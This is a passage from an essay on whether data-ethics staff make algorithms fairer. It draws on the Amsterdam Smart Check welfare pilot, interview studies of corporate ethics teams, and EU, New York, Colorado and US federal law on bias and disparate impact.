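Evaluations of ethics teaching have the same limitation. Horton, McIlraith and colleagues (2022, *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses*) reported that ethics sessions within computing courses at the University of Toronto increased students' interest in the subject and their confidence in dealing with it. These are reasonable aims for a course, but a confident student can still delete the column for sex and assume that this makes the model fair. A better test would be to check the models students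 build, as Cowgill and colleagues did with their engineers.

### An analogy with diversity programmes

Personnel research has compared diversity training with making someone responsible for diversity. This research concerns the make-up of company management, not algorithms, so it is only an analogy. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and measured how the shares of white women, Black women and Black men in management changed after an employer adopted each kind of diversity programme.

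Programmes that made someone responsible for diversity, such as a committee, dedicated staff or a plan with targets, led to the broadest gains. Mentoring and networking had modest effects, and efforts to reduce managers' bias through training and performance evaluations had the least effect. Training worked better in workplaces where someone was also responsible for results.

If the same holds for algorithms, assigning someone to look for bias would reduce bias more than sending every engineer on a course, and the course would work better once that person was in place. This fits the engineers' experiment, in which most people ignored good advice when nobody had to check that they followed it.

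The gains in women managers after employers appointed diversity staff may not carry over to data-ethics staff. Women in management are easy to count, but a biased model can look fair on one measure and unfair on another, so the person responsible needs technical skill as well as a mandate. The employers also chose their own programmes, so one that appointed diversity staff may have become more committed to change in the same year, and that commitment could have produced some of the gains.

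### What studies of industry have found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies that questioned or observed people who build AI in companies. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies, and only two studies ran a controlled experiment. The review is therefore a good guide to what practitioners do and believe, but it offers little evidence on whether any of it makes their products less biased.

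Awareness of fairness has grown among developers. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who did not think fairness was relevant to their work. In one of the better comparisons, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Practice has also become more organised. In the early studies, developers discovered biases by accident or discussed them informally, while many practitioners in studies published since 2023 describe established testing procedures.

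Knowledge has not kept up. More than 120 of the papers found that even people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise or training to do it well. Deng and colleagues describe several kinds of mistake:

- Practitioners who wanted to use fairness software did not understand how its measures differed, for example that disparate impact and equal opportunity are different standards.
- Some tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, which leaves the proxies in place.
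- Some ran every measure that the software offered, without knowing what each one meant, and used the results to argue that their model was fair.

The last mistake can make a biased model look better than no testing would. Suppose that a biased model has a 20% chance of passing any one of ten tests, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes at least one is

$$1-0.8^{10}=89\%$$

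The true figure would be lower because real tests overlap, but a team that is allowed to choose its measure after seeing the results can usually find a favorable one. An employee who understands the measures could prevent this by making the team choose in advance.

These findings support the claim that ordinary engineering training leaves gaps, but they also suggest that giving someone a data-ethics job title does not necessarily fill them. People with backgrounds in ethics, law or design often struggled to turn principles into instructions that engineers could use, and engineers struggled to explain test results to everyone else. Someone who fits the British government's description of a data ethicist might know that a model needs testing but be unable to tell whether the team has chosen a sensible test.

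Many of the reviewed papers recommend more training, at university or through mentoring at work. Deng and colleagues also report that generative AI has widened the gap, because practitioners struggle to define a fair output for a system that can write almost anything. But a recommendation from practitioners who feel undertrained doesn't show that training would make their systems fairer.

Experiments are also scarce because they require many comparable systems. Suppose that 40% of a company's systems fail the four-fifths rule when no specialist is involved, and that a specialist would cut this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even that large an effect, researchers would need about 160 projects, with specialists assigned at random to half of them. Few companies build that many comparable systems, so several would have to take part and share their results.

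### Amsterdam's welfare model

Case studies can fill some of the gap, but there are few of them too. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent researchers have evaluated the systems public bodies use. Amsterdam is an exception. The city tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications and let journalists examine the result.

The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers decided which applications to pass to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to take over the screening, so that investigators would examine fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

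According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city followed nearly every recommendation for building such a system ethically. It chose a model whose reasoning people can inspect and limited it to 15 features. It left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes. It consulted its data protection officer, the city's personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of whom approved. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register adds that Amsterdam assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and trained staff not to trust the model too much.

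The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's criticism led the city to drop some features, including age, but the council still opposed the project. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

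The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in this data. The labels depended on staff members' subjective view of what deserved investigation, and more than half of the examples were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

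### Choosing a measure and correcting the model

The city had to choose a definition of "fair". The table compares how the original model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality, using four measures that Lighthouse Reports calculated.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
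| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants more harshly by the last measure and all other applicants more harshly by the other three. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly across groups.

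That choice has a drawback. The third row is the false positive rate, and it equals the second row divided by the share of the group that did not warrant investigation. The table implies that this share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the rest. If the city had corrected the model until it wrongly flagged 14% of each group, the false positive rates would have been

$$\frac{0.14}{0.53}=26\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.14}{0.40}=35\%$$

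A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have been more likely to be investigated than a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong. As in the COMPAS dispute, no choice would have satisfied every measure of fairness.

The city then tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at nearly twice the rate of people with a Western one, and men at a 14% higher rate than women. Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

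The team reweighted the training data to weaken the link between non-Western nationality and the label "investigation worthy". Most of the gap by nationality disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Lighthouse Reports found that other gaps had grown, one between nationalities in how often a flag was wrong, and another between full-time parents and people without children. The city had never tested for the effect on parents.

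### The pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was about as good as they were at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It was again biased by nationality and sex, but in the opposite direction. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than people of other nationalities.

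Half the cases in the model's training data were suspicious, so it overestimated the likelihood that new cases were suspicious and flagged too many of them at the city's cutoff. A higher cutoff would have fixed this part of the failure. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes equally. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The standard for counting a flag as wrong could also have changed, because it depended on staff's subjective judgments about whether an application warranted investigation.

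In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The model's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and better detection than staff among its advantages, although the pilot contradicted both claims.

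### Whether Amsterdam counts for or against such staff

Amsterdam's Smart Check is evidence more about careful practice than about employing data-ethics staff. Data scientists and fraud investigators built it with outside advice. An ethicist on the staff would probably have asked for much the same precautions.

The case counts against such work as a way to make a biased system fair. The team found a bias, applied a standard correction and got a good test result, but the model was still biased when the city used it on real applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, told reporters that the city had used every tool in "the responsible-AI tool kit" on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea".

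The case supports using trained staff if the purpose is to keep a biased system from doing lasting damage. The city checked for group differences during the pilot, found them within months and stopped. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Neither is a controlled comparison, but the difference in how soon officials learned of a problem is hard to attribute to luck.

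The benefit to applicants is less certain, because Amsterdam went back to using the caseworkers whose bias it had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping the model was also a decision to keep the biased human process. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times, and a specialist responsible only for algorithms would have had no reason to press for it.

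The official reviewers approved the model, but De Zwart warned that reweighting by migration background could leave other groups, such as migrant women, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The later finding about parents revealed just this kind of problem. His warning supports employing someone who asks about groups that nobody has measured, although neither he nor the Participation Council had been able to stop the project.

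Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, saw the evidence of bias and still wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, so the evidence alone did not decide whether the work would continue. Groot Wassink had the power to refuse. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm "contained enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

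## Why ethics staff are overruled, and what could give them authority

Data-ethics staff seldom have the kind of authority Rutger Groot Wassink had to stop Amsterdam's welfare model. In interviews, they describe finding a problem and then depending on someone else to decide whether fixing it is worth a delay.

### Staff who can only persuade

The person who decides is usually a product manager, who controls the budget, the engineers' time and the launch date. Suppose that an ethics team finds a bias a month before a launch. A manager who considers only the company's money will delay the launch to fix it if

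$$p\,L>D$$

where $p$ is the chance that somebody exposes the bias, $L$ is what the company would then lose, and $D$ is the cost of the delay.

If there is a 2% chance of losing $5 million, the expected loss is $100,000, so the manager will not accept a delay that costs $200,000. This calculation leaves out the harm to the people whom the system treats unfairly. Ethics staff can try to change the manager's estimates, and much of the work they describe in interviews consists of doing so.

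*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Most said their employers acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Some raised the threat of exposure in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica found out. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs. In several cases the company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use.

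Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current and former ethics staff at technology companies. Few met open hostility. Engineers and managers generally said they wanted to help, but the way their companies organised work got in the way:

- Product teams often asked for an ethics review after they had trained the model, when a serious change would delay the launch. Reviews at the design stage went better, because changing direction was still cheap.
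- Companies rewarded staff for improving figures such as revenue or monthly users. One intern's job was to prove that restricting a product would cost less than the harm it caused. He never saw evidence strong enough to do so.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

Some staff adapted by avoiding the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offering instead to help make a better product. This can work when bias also makes a product worse for many customers, but it is less useful when the people harmed are not customers, such as job applicants whom an employer's software rejects.

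Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said the company was well managed and fairness issues rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

The third study, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), draws on interviews with 26 US-based professionals at eight companies, held between February and July 2023. They had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measurement rarely gets in a product team's way, while a fix may take up its time or require it to drop a feature. One team got a fairness measure built into the system its company used to test product changes, but could not make anybody act on the results. A scientist brought in three months before a major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find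 or what you think."

The prospect of regulation persuaded product teams, as did evidence that the bias was also a defect in the product. Companies rarely gave priority to other problems, so Ahlawat and colleagues call the result a "minimum viable ethics".

These studies rely on what ethics staff said about their own jobs, and all three recruited some participants through others. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached refused to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements, and their experiences may have been better or worse than those reported. The most recent interviews are more than three years old. But the accounts agree closely across four years and dozens of employers, and they fit the wider literature. In the review by Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of 161 studies reported that companies gave this work low priority.

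### What principles cost startups

A company's statement of principles reveals little until the company has to give something up to follow it. In early 2021, Bessen, Impink and Seamans asked AI startups about such sacrifices for *Ethical AI Development* (2022). They approached 3,790 firms and 225 replied. Of the 160 with fuller data, 93 (58%) had ethical principles for AI. The table shows what those firms said their principles had led them to do.

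| Action | Firms | Share of the 93 with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 40% |
| Dropped training data | 33 | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 11% |

More than half of the firms with principles said they had acted on them at a cost in at least one of these ways, though the paper stresses that many never had. The real share is probably lower, because only 6% of the firms answered, and founders who take ethics seriously were presumably more willing to do so.

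These actions may not all reduce bias, either. A startup that drops data to protect people's privacy could make its model less fair if the dropped data covered a group that was already underrepresented.

Startups that had changed their staffing or deleted data to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, were 18 percentage points more likely to have dropped training data because of their principles. Bessen and colleagues do not claim that the law caused this, and firms that already handled data carefully may have differed in other ways. But the finding fits what ethics staff say, which is that regulation is their best argument.

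### What happened to well-known teams

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades* and co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper ignored relevant research. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential files outside the company.

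In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. An earlier reorganisation had cut the team from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. According to Platformer, an executive told the team during that reorganisation that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft said that it remained committed to responsible AI, and it kept a separate office that sets its rules on the subject.

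Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to its generative AI product group. It said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the change would help it do this work on a larger scale. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews of product changes. Meta said people would still review new and complex issues. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which had worked on the company's broad mission rather than on discrimination, and called this a routine reorganisation.

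Some of these explanations are plausible. Ethics staff who move into product groups lose some independence but are involved earlier, as many of them had asked to be. To judge whether the moves helped, outsiders would need to know how many products the staff had changed before and after each one, and the companies' announcements did not include those figures.

### Whether such teams are public relations

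Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing", or employing ethicists to look responsible while changing little. Ali and colleagues partly support the charge. They describe a gap, which organisational researchers call decoupling, between companies' published principles and their products. They also cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of algorithm auditors said that, at least once, an organisation they audited had not carried out their recommendations. The figure does not show what share of recommendations organisations ignored.

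Ali and colleagues consider ethics washing too simple an explanation. Their interviewees did get some products changed, though success depended on whom they knew and how well they argued. Ahlawat and colleagues found companies where an initially optional review had become compulsory before release, alongside privacy and security checks. A company that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to do that.

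How a company acts on its ethics team's findings matters more than why it hired the team. Staff hired for appearances may still get a model fixed, and even a well-meaning company may ignore its ethics staff when a launch is late. A company accused of hiring them for appearances could respond by publishing how often they had delayed, changed or stopped a product.

### A veto, a reporting line and protection from dismissal

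Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 groups discussed how a typical AI company could improve. Several groups said that people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, should be able to stop a system without being overruled.

A veto takes the decision away from the manager who stands to lose from a delay, whereas a compulsory review leaves it with that manager. The scientist who was told that the findings did not matter worked at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures. The survey of AI governance roles described earlier suggests that a genuine veto is also uncommon.

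Some ethics staff do not want this power. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed thought their job was to provide information, and that product managers were better placed to weigh it against a product's benefits. They have a point, because someone who is blamed for harmful launches but gets no credit for useful ones will tend to block too much. Stopping a system can also leave a biased human process in place, as it did in Amsterdam.

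Restricting the veto to cases where a model breaches a limit agreed in advance avoids much of this difficulty. The call-centre company's rule for switching off its model worked this way.

Ethics staff who report to the board can appeal a product manager's decision to the directors. This should help when the obstacle is one manager's deadline. It helps much less when the company's leaders set the deadline, as Microsoft's apparently did, because the non-executive directors would then have to be willing to oppose those leaders.

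Neither arrangement helps staff who expect to lose their jobs for using it. Ali and colleagues interviewed a man who had started his company's work on AI ethics and left because he expected to become a whistleblower without any protection. Other interviewees said that people from marginalised groups felt the most pressure to speak up and took the greatest risk by doing so.

The GDPR offers a model for protecting ethics staff. It requires public authorities, and companies that handle certain kinds of data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. Under Article 38, the employer may not tell the officer how to carry out the job's legal tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

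The protection has limits. An officer can advise and monitor but cannot block a project, and Amsterdam's officer approved the welfare model. An employer can also dismiss an officer for other reasons. In 2022, after the German company Leistritz dismissed its officer during a reorganisation, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries can require a more serious reason for dismissal than the GDPR does. An ethicist with only the GDPR's protection could therefore still lose the job if the company closed the whole team. Most ethicists lack even that protection, because the GDPR covers data protection officers and the EU's newer law on AI creates no similar post.

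### Duties under European law

The AI Act of 2024 turns several of an ethicist's usual requests into legal duties. These duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing.

Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for gaps and for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority".

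The word "authority" matters most here because many staff in the interview studies could spot a problem but had no power to act on it. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). A fine of that size could raise the expected loss in the manager's calculation well above the cost of a delay.

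But companies do not yet have to comply. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the duties were due to apply. It moved the deadline for systems used in areas such as employment and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, had a separate deadline, which moved back by 12 months. An ethicist can no longer tell colleagues that a hiring or credit model must be ready by August 2026, because they now have 16 more months.

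Another amendment helps ethics staff by extending the legal basis on which organisations may process personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Some of those interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* had no such data and had to use language, region or postcode instead.

Article 4 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires companies that develop or use AI to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy". This duty began to apply in February 2025, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the Act's amendments, states that they rolled back nothing already in force. A company can meet the duty with a general course for all staff, so Article 4 supports the case for training more than the case for specialists. The engineers' experiment gives little reason to expect such a course to reduce bias much.

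Denmark tried a lighter duty in section 99d of its Financial Statements Act, which required large companies, for financial years from 2021, to describe their data ethics policy in their annual reports or explain why they had none. This requirement gives an ethicist a reason to raise the subject with the board once a year. It does not require companies to test their models, and a company without a policy can comply by explaining why.

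### New York City and Colorado

New York City has the best evidence on how a legal duty works in practice. Since July 2023, an employer there may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The audit compares selection rates by sex and race, including combinations of the two, and the employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. The law does not set a minimum ratio between groups' selection rates, and it does not require audits to cover age or disability.

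*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

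Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost more than $500,000. But a manager who thinks the chance of a fine is 1% would put the expected cost at about $5,000.

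The law creates work for outside auditors and gives a company's own staff a reason to ask for a test, but it doesn't help those staff argue that the company should act on a bad result.

Colorado's 2024 AI law went much further, but it never took effect. It would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Organisations using AI for these decisions would also have had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's effects every year, which is close to a job description for data-ethics staff. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that concentrates on notices, explanations and human review. The new law, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the annual assessments, so companies will not need ethics staff to run them.

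### The federal retreat in the United States

The federal government has stopped much of its enforcement against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

On 9 June 2026 the department addressed employment in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memorandum for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans workplace discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The memorandum concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they can make employers liable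 for unequal results regardless of the employers' likely intent.

The argument is that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so an employer who fears a lawsuit will start choosing people by race to even out the results. The Office of Legal Counsel gives the example of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion test. The city could keep the results and risk a lawsuit over the racial gap, or discard them because of race. It discarded them, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was illegal because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for keeping them.

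Under the memorandum's narrow reading of the law, an employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one.

The weak point is the wording of the statute. In 1991 Congress required a practice with a disparate impact to be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", and a practice that is merely convenient is hard to call necessary. The worry about New Haven is more serious, because an employer can respond to a disparity by favouring a race, but it can also respond by finding a better test, which need not involve anybody's race.

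The memorandum weakens the legal argument data-ethics staff can make for questioning a label. The call-centre company's plan to predict managers' ratings would presumably count as helpful to the business, even though the managers underrated women. The memorandum also makes some corrections look risky, because the Office of Legal Counsel treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. An ethicist who retrains a finished model until a racial group's selection ratio reaches 0.8 could be accused of this. The memorandum therefore makes it more valuable for ethicists to be involved at the start, when they can get the team to predict a better measure of performance and have a sound business reason for the change.

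The EEOC has begun to act on this approach. On 30 June it withdrew two documents that were nearly 40 years old (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). A proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, has gone to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Engineers who had just been shown a fairness test often asked ethics staff what score they had to reach, and typically guessed 80%. Without the guidelines, staff would have no official figure to give them.

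The memorandum does not change the law that courts apply. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the memorandum binds only the EEOC, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain. People can therefore still bring cases like Mobley v. Workday, and the age claim in that case falls under a different statute anyway. The National Women's Law Center, which campaigns against sex discrimination, argues in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* that courts will continue to hold employers liable under the existing standard.

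An employer that stops testing its hiring models because the EEOC has lost interest could therefore still lose in court. Its ethics staff can warn managers about that risk, but an applicant would have to discover the bias, find a lawyer and prove the case without the agency's help.
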